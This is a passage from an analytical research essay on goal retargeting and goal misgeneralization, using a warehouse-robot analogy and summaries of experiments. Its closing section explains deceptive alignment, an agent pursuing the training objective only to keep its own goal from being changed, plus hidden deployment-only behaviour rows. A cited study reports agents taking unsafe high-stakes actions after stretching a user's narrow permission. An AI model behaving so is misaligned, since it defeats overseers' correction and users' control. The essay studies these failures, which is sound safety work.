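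These edits may not have changed the network's goal. Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but a channel that tracks the cheese could equally be part of the network's perception. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit to a single number may similarly have made the network behave as if the cheese had moved, without changing why it went to cheese. Moving the sign for bay A would also send a warehouse robot somewhere new without giving it a new goal. For a navigation task, the practical result may be the same either way. But the edit doesn't let engineers make the network look for something other than cheese or the corner.

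### Later attempts to edit goals

Bush and colleagues got more reliable results in their Sokoban study, but they edited the network's route and left its goal of getting boxes onto targets unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues could choose a base model's destination by changing its activations, but they had trained a separate matrix for each destination.

The 2024 project *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* tried to train an agent whose goal would be easy to find. The agent moved around a small grid and earned a high reward for picking up either the purple or the blue key. Training switched between the two colours every 15 rounds. At first, the agent needed more than 15 rounds to do well with either colour, but later it usually earned at least 0.9, out of a maximum of about 1, by the end of each period. It must therefore have kept something useful for both tasks when the colour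 changed. The author guessed that this included a modular goal and planned to edit the agent so that it collected a colour it had never trained on. But quick retraining is only indirect evidence of an editable goal, because training can change many weights at once.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a more direct test of Wentworth's idea. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters, and many tasks require completing others first. The author hoped this variety would encourage a general ability to pursue different goals.

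The first approach was to read the agent's goals from its activations. Probes could predict which item the agent would gather or craft next, but probes given only the game state did this just as well. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The second approach worked better. The author trained copies of the agent with new rewards, such as one only for killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. When the author transplanted the weights for two goals together, the agent mostly pursued both.

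However, each set of weights worked for only one kind of goal, and finding those weights required first training a copy of the agent for that goal. There was no single place to write an arbitrary new goal. The author concluded that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no retargetable long-term reasoning. Swapping the weights resembles replacing the rows for bay A in a dispatcher's table with rows from a robot that has already learned to deliver to bay B.

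Changing what counts as similar to the goal can also redirect an agent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that heads for places whose internal representation resembles that of its goal. The agent went to the nearest such region even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. When the researchers fixed the representations of a patch in one room, the agent often detoured into that patch, even on trips where it eventually reached the real goal. Such an edit can therefore add an unwanted stop without removing the old goal.

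### Instructions, internal goals and competence

Three properties of a controller are easy to confuse: accepting a new instruction, having an internal goal that engineers can edit, and remaining competent under an arbitrary goal.

A robot can accept instructions without giving engineers any control over how it responds to them. Suppose it delivers undamaged parcels to the bay named in the order and takes damaged ones to the rubbish skip. Changing the order from bay A to bay B redirects only the undamaged parcels, because the rule for damaged ones isn't part of the order. To change that rule, engineers would have to find and edit it, or retrain the robot.

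Conversely, a system's goal can be editable even if the system accepts no instructions. For example, a robot may store its destination in a memory slot that engineers can overwrite but that no order can change.

Neither property guarantees competence under the new goal. Stockfish's programmers could change its goal to anything they can define on a chessboard, but it would be much worse at achieving most of these goals than it is at winning. The goal-conditioned warehouse controller might accept "bay D" as an input and still drive to the wrong place. Conversely, a planner whose goal was spread across millions of weights might pursue almost any goal well if engineers knew how to replace its current one.

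People accept a wide variety of instructions. Wentworth's example was a colleague who had to build a prototype of an office, deal with neighbours' complaints at a party and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Wentworth inferred that people have a retargetable search process, although he thought most people seldom use it. Shah doubted that we could easily retarget an adult, even if we could read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth thought we could, but expected the result to differ greatly from a normal human, because it would pursue only its one target.

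Language models also accept many instructions, but researchers don't necessarily know how to redirect them by changing their activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared reading a model's activations with changing them. Activations from the end of the model's reasoning predicted fairly well how settled it was on one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for length alone. But when the researchers added a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction.

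They tried only some layers and directions, and they had no direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their method could steer it. The test also concerned single actions rather than goals. Still, being able to read something in a model's activations doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Even when activation edits work, they may make the model less competent. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), such methods depend on a suitable layer and direction, and can make a model's text less fluent or its reasoning worse.

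### Safer or only harder to redirect

Wentworth suggested that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous, because dangerous intelligence may require one. But if Shah is right that powerful systems probably won't have such a search, a system could be both dangerous and hard to retarget.

A dispatching controller is safer than a planner in one respect. A planner given a bad goal can find combinations of modules that nobody has used before, and any of the 64 sequences could serve that goal. A dispatcher can use only the combinations that its rows produce, so it can't discover on its own that a driving module and a door-opening module are enough to get into a restricted room.

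The dispatcher's goal may be harder to correct, however. Suppose ten kinds of parcel should go to bay B instead of bay A, and engineers get each edit right 95% of the time. If the planner has one goal for all ten kinds, a single edit has a 95% chance of correcting everything and a 5% chance of sending every parcel to the wrong place. If the dispatcher needs a separate edit for each kind, the chance of getting all ten right is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. On average, 5% of the parcels go to the wrong place in both cases. A failed edit to the planner does more harm, but someone will probably notice it on the first day. Failed edits to the dispatcher usually affect only one or two kinds of parcel, and if one of these is rare, its parcels could keep going to bay A for months.

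In a trained network, engineers don't have a list of the rows. They can't tell from a few successful deliveries whether they have changed all the relevant weights, so they have to test the network in many situations after each edit. The extra ways of tracking cheese in the maze network show that researchers can easily miss part of a mechanism.

Lack of search doesn't by itself cause these difficulties. A dispatcher with a destination slot is easy to redirect even though it doesn't search, and a planner may be very hard to redirect if its goal is spread across its weights. Engineers who want a correctable controller should therefore make the goal an explicit input and train with many different goals, whether or not the controller searches.

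The harm a redirected controller can do still depends on its modules. If one module can plan a whole task by itself, a dispatcher's inability to plan provides little protection.

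## How a controller without search can be misaligned

A robot may reliably take damaged parcels to the rubbish skip even though nobody wanted it to. We can call it pseudo-aligned only if it is a mesa-optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in training but not everywhere else. If the two objectives agree everywhere, the mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned. A dispatching controller has no mesa-objective, so it is neither pseudo-aligned nor robustly aligned.

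A dispatcher that does no search isn't a mesa-optimizer, but that gives us no reason to trust it. Hubinger and colleagues treat misaligned mesa-optimizers as one kind of "reward-result gap", a term they take from Jan Leike and co-authors. Such a gap exists when the reward that trained a system differs from the reward we would infer from its behaviour. A dispatcher can have this gap too, but the cause can't be a wrong mesa-objective, because the dispatcher doesn't have one.

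### The three forms of pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment. All three have rough counterparts in a control-only system.

In **proxy alignment**, the mesa-optimizer pursues a stand-in for the base objective. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps the floor clean in training, but if the robot later gets the chance, it scatters the dust and sweeps it up again. Another robot maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and starts vacuuming the soil from a potted plant when that works better.

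A dispatcher whose table has the row "if dust is ahead, vacuum" also relies on a stand-in. It might empty the plant pot if its dust detector responds to soil. But it won't scatter dust unless the table has a row for that, and training did not favor adding one.

**Approximate alignment** occurs when a network can't represent the base objective exactly. Suppose the warehouse robot should handle more fragile parcels more gently, with fragility rated from 0 to 10, but its table has only two rows, split at 5. A parcel rated 4.9 then gets the same treatment as one rated 0. Engineers can notice this kind of error during training if the training data includes such parcels, whereas a proxy can fit the training data perfectly.

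A mesa-optimizer with **suboptimality alignment** has the wrong objective but behaves well because it makes mistakes. The paper gives the example of a robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists after cleaning.

In a control-only system, errors in two components can cancel out in a similar way. Suppose the controller's table and the driving module's map both have bays A and B swapped. Every parcel still arrives where it should, so training doesn't correct either mistake. If engineers later correct only the map, every parcel goes to the wrong bay. In both examples, improving one part of the system exposes a fault in another.

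### Goal misgeneralization

The broader term "goal misgeneralization" can apply to a dispatcher. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by behaviour and doesn't require the system to represent a goal. It occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

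Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different test. They ask whether a system earns little reward in the new situation and whether its path $\tau$ looks more like the work of an agent pursuing some reward than of a "device" that merely runs a fixed policy:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on example paths in a small grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of belonging to an agent, while a path that got stuck had only a 0.0674 probability. The test uses only the path, so a dispatcher that reliably went to the former location could also pass as an agent.

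Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues more accurately treat the two as separate phenomena that can occur together. A robustly aligned mesa-optimizer doesn't misgeneralize its goal, and a system can misgeneralize its goal without searching.

### Sorting parcels by colour

Suppose the warehouse has two loading bays, and a label on each parcel names the right one. In training, every parcel for bay A is blue and every parcel for bay B is red. The dispatching controller learns two rows for choosing a destination:

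- Holding a blue parcel: drive to bay A.
- Holding a red parcel: drive to bay B.

After training, a new supplier uses whatever packaging is available, so a parcel's colour matches its label only half the time. The robot sends every mismatched parcel to the wrong bay, so it now misroutes half of all parcels, up from none in training. It still grips parcels, opens doors and finds both bays as well as before.

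A robot that chose bays by tossing a coin would also take half the parcels to the right bay. We can tell it apart from the dispatcher by sorting the results by colour, because the dispatcher takes every blue parcel to bay A and the coin-tosser takes only half of them there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar check on trained agents, measuring how well they did in levels that don't distinguish the proxy goal from the true one, and how well they achieved the proxy goal. If both scores are high, a poor result on the true goal isn't simply incompetence.

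*CoinRun* (2023) shows that a success rate can be misleading without such a check. An agent was trained in the platform game of that name, where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline that just cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes may have been accidental.

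Whether the colour-sorting robot meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether it can read labels. If it already reads them to print receipts, engineers need only change the conditions in two rows, so the robot was capable of the intended task. If it can detect only colour, this is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the robot to be capable of the intended task, so the robot could meet it either way.

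The training data fit both rules equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that if training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training. The training process may instead happen to favour the right rule.

A few training examples in which colour and label disagree can help. If 2% of the training parcels had the wrong colour, sorting by colour would be right 98% of the time and sorting by label 100%, so training would somewhat favour sorting by label. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

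However, training can fail to distinguish two goals even when the data does. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded for light and has a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is light would both press it as often as they can, so they would get the same reward.

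Search wouldn't prevent the colour mistake. A planning controller that tested for "blue parcel at bay A or red parcel at bay B" would misroute the same 500 parcels. It would also be more persistent. If someone locked the usual door to bay A, it would look for another route to take a blue parcel to the wrong place, while the dispatcher might stop at the door.

### Four sources of error

A fault in any of four places can send a parcel to the wrong bay. Suppose the robot takes a red parcel labelled "A" to bay B.

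| Source of error | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the situation | The label reader reports "B" because the parcel is red |
| Choosing the goal | The label reader reports "A", but the table sets the destination by colour |
| Choosing the module | The destination is bay A, but the controller calls "put down" as the robot passes bay B |
| An objective inside a module | The controller calls "drive to bay A", but training rewarded the driving module for short trips, and it stops at the nearer bay |

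Engineers can often tell these cases apart by recording the messages between components. If the controller called "drive to bay A" and the robot drove to bay B, the fault is in the driving module. The first two rows are harder to tell apart from the outside because they lead to the same calls. But if the label reader is at fault, the robot's receipts will be wrong too.

Barnett's red-seeking lander could equally have either fault, but the warehouse robot would need a better label reader to fix one and different rows in the table to fix the other.

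Some agents first propose a target and then try to reach it, which separates the second source from the last two. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a component that evaluates proposed targets can reject bad ones before the agent pursues them. But a component that checks only whether the robot can reach a target won't catch the colour mistake, because the robot can reach both bays.

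A learned score isn't a reliable guide to the source either. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. The critic scored positions near the end wall highest, and the coin made no discernible difference to its scores. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's scores favoured staying. An engineer who took those scores for the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall.

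### Good modules in a bad sequence

A system can also fail when every module does exactly what its engineers tested it for. Suppose some parcels contain medicine that may spend at most 30 minutes outside the cold store. The robot has separate modules for packing, labelling and loading, and engineers require each to finish within 15 minutes. Each takes 12 minutes, so all three pass. Together they take

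$$12 + 12 + 12 = 36 \text{ minutes},$$

and the medicine spoils.

The dispatcher learned this sequence on parcels without a time limit, and no row in its table represents the total time. A planning controller would also spoil the medicine if its goal left out the limit, but with the limit included, it could predict the 36 minutes and label the parcel inside the cold store instead.

The same can happen with software tools. One tool might summarize a customer's file and another post messages to a public website. Each can pass its own safety tests, but a controller that calls the first and then the second publishes private information. Engineers therefore have to test sequences of modules as well as individual modules, and there are far more sequences than modules.

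### Early experiments with trained agents

Langosco and colleagues ran a maze experiment that closely resembles the parcel example. They trained a neural network to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time. They then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 attempts, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem.

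The network could still find its way through new mazes. Whether it pursued the wrong goal depends on what its designers wanted, since going to yellow things and going to diagonal lines would have earned the same reward in training.

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid that started with five monsters, five apples and five shields. It gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. A successful agent could therefore destroy all the monsters and no longer need shields, so the best strategy was to concentrate on shields while there were monsters and on apples afterwards.

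The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step games. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest games had little reason to learn when to stop collecting shields. In the 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games. The results are averages over eight agents for each training length, with 100 games per agent.

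A dispatcher with the row "shield nearby: pick it up" would make the same mistake if the row had no condition about monsters. But neither experiment tested whether the networks searched. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### Evidence from language models

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that work somewhat like dispatchers. They trained a small model on answers by two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused if it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time.

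The researchers then used reinforcement learning on prompts marked A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but on the same questions marked B it fell from 0.40 to 0.

They explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$. Reinforcement learning then increases

$$J = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

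where $r_i$ is the reward that policy $i$ earns on the training prompts. Bob earns nothing on A prompts, so his weight falls towards zero, and his correct answers to B prompts disappear with him. Training changes which policy the model uses, while the policies themselves stay largely the same. The researchers put both policies there on purpose, so their result shows that this kind of failure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

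Current commercial agents can make a similar mistake without further training. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) had agents do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it, in one of six ways, that it didn't need to ask. The agent could write a note about the session, and the researchers gave it that note in a new session with a different task.

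The new tasks simulated actions with much higher stakes, such as redirecting a large payment. On a ten-point scale, a model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 and those of the new tasks at a median of 9. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an unsafe action in fewer than 1% of attempts. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task.

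Liang and colleagues represent a complete note as $(\text{act}, c_0)$, meaning "act without asking in context $c_0$". A note that leaves out the context becomes $(\text{act}, \cdot)$ and applies everywhere, like a row in a dispatcher's table that is missing its condition. If only 5% of later tasks resemble the original chore, an agent that follows the shortened note also acts without asking in the other 95%. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had given.

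Giving the two models a full transcript of the chore also raised their unsafe-action rates, to between 10% and 60%, so the shortened notes don't fully explain the unsafe actions. The results show that a capable agent can apply a harmless rule far outside the situation where it learned it. They don't show that training gave the agents a wrong goal, because the cause was a memory formed during use. The study didn't examine whether the agents compared possible outcomes before acting.

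### Piecemeal or systematic errors

These failures are more worrying if they point in the same direction. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski gives a reason to doubt that they would in systems without a represented goal, but he also argues that compressed strategies can still share a wrong direction.

Suppose a dispatcher sorts parcels of ten colours using a table with one row per colour, and training gets each row wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. On average one row is wrong, and the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose all the rows rely on the same label reader, which training gets wrong with a probability of 10%. The average number of errors is the same, but the chance that all ten rows fail together is 10% because the errors have a common cause. Neither dispatcher needs to represent a goal for these errors to occur.

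Sorting by colour is a systematic error of this kind. But it affects only decisions that depend on colour, and gives us no reason to expect the robot to hide misrouted parcels or resist correction. Demski thinks systems without search could also follow "perverse instrumental incentives", because effective strategies often include steps such as acquiring resources.

Langosco and colleagues found a mild example in a maze where agents use keys to open chests. They rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. Collecting every key had been useful in training, when keys were scarce.

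The best evidence for consistent errors in simple agents comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new combinations. If an agent's preferences are coherent, we should be able to give each object a score so that

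$$P(\text{choose } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The researchers estimated the scores from some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases, although training had never required the agents to choose between the objects in these pairs. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted after a second round with a different goal.

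These agents generally preferred shape to colour, unlike the one that chose the yellow gem, so the direction of an error is hard to predict from a single experiment. Brown and Young didn't test for search, and their result doesn't require it, because a network that simply responded more strongly to some features than to others would also have coherent preferences.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a different pattern in language models. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into a consistent part and a random part:

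$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. The dispatcher that sorts by colour makes the same mistakes every time, so its incoherence is 0. A robot that chooses a bay by tossing a coin scores 1 for the right bay and 0 for the wrong one. Its average score is 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25 and its variance is 0.25. Its total error is 0.5, the same as the dispatcher's, but half of that comes from variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

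Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their error. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

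However, their measure captures only whether a model repeats the same mistake on one task, not whether its mistakes on different tasks serve the same end. A dispatcher with ten unrelated wrong rows would also have an incoherence of 0. *The Memory Trap* gives better evidence on this point. The notes came only from coding chores, but in all five Claude models that Liang and colleagues tested, the rate of unsafe actions in everyday tasks was within 9 percentage points of the rate in coding tasks. A single broad rule pushed behaviour in the same direction across very different areas.

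The argument for piecemeal errors is therefore strongest for a controller whose rows have little in common. Demski's reply is more convincing for trained networks, which usually reuse the same features in many decisions. However, none of these experiments shows a system that combines many different skills in pursuit of one wrong end without representing a goal.

Consistency can also make an error more harmful. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

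### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective in training only so that training won't change its own objective. They give three conditions:

1. Its objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. It knows that training is selecting it for some base objective, and has some idea of what that is.
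3. It expects the threat of being changed to go away eventually.

Their example is an agent that wants to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It plays five rounds, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times.

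A planning controller could meet all three conditions if its goal covered future rounds and its model of the world included its own training. The warehouse planner doesn't meet them, because it scores only the result of the current delivery. The scoring controller has no model to predict what training will do. A dispatcher that only matches situations to calls has no objective to protect. Demski thinks deception doesn't strictly require search if a system keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of the world. But a dispatcher that only stores a destination would also need information about its training and would have to use it to choose its calls.

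A dispatcher could still *behave* like a deceptive system if it had one row for training and another for real use. Training wouldn't favour a harmful second row, but it wouldn't remove one that was never used during training. Such a row could be there by accident or because someone had tampered with the system. The dispatcher wouldn't have worked out that waiting was to its advantage, so engineers might expose the row by changing whatever cue triggers it.

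A control-only architecture can also contain a deceptively aligned module. A route-finder whose objective ends with each trip doesn't meet the first condition for deceptive alignment. A learned module that plans whole orders might meet all three, and the dispatcher would keep calling it as long as its rows specified that module.
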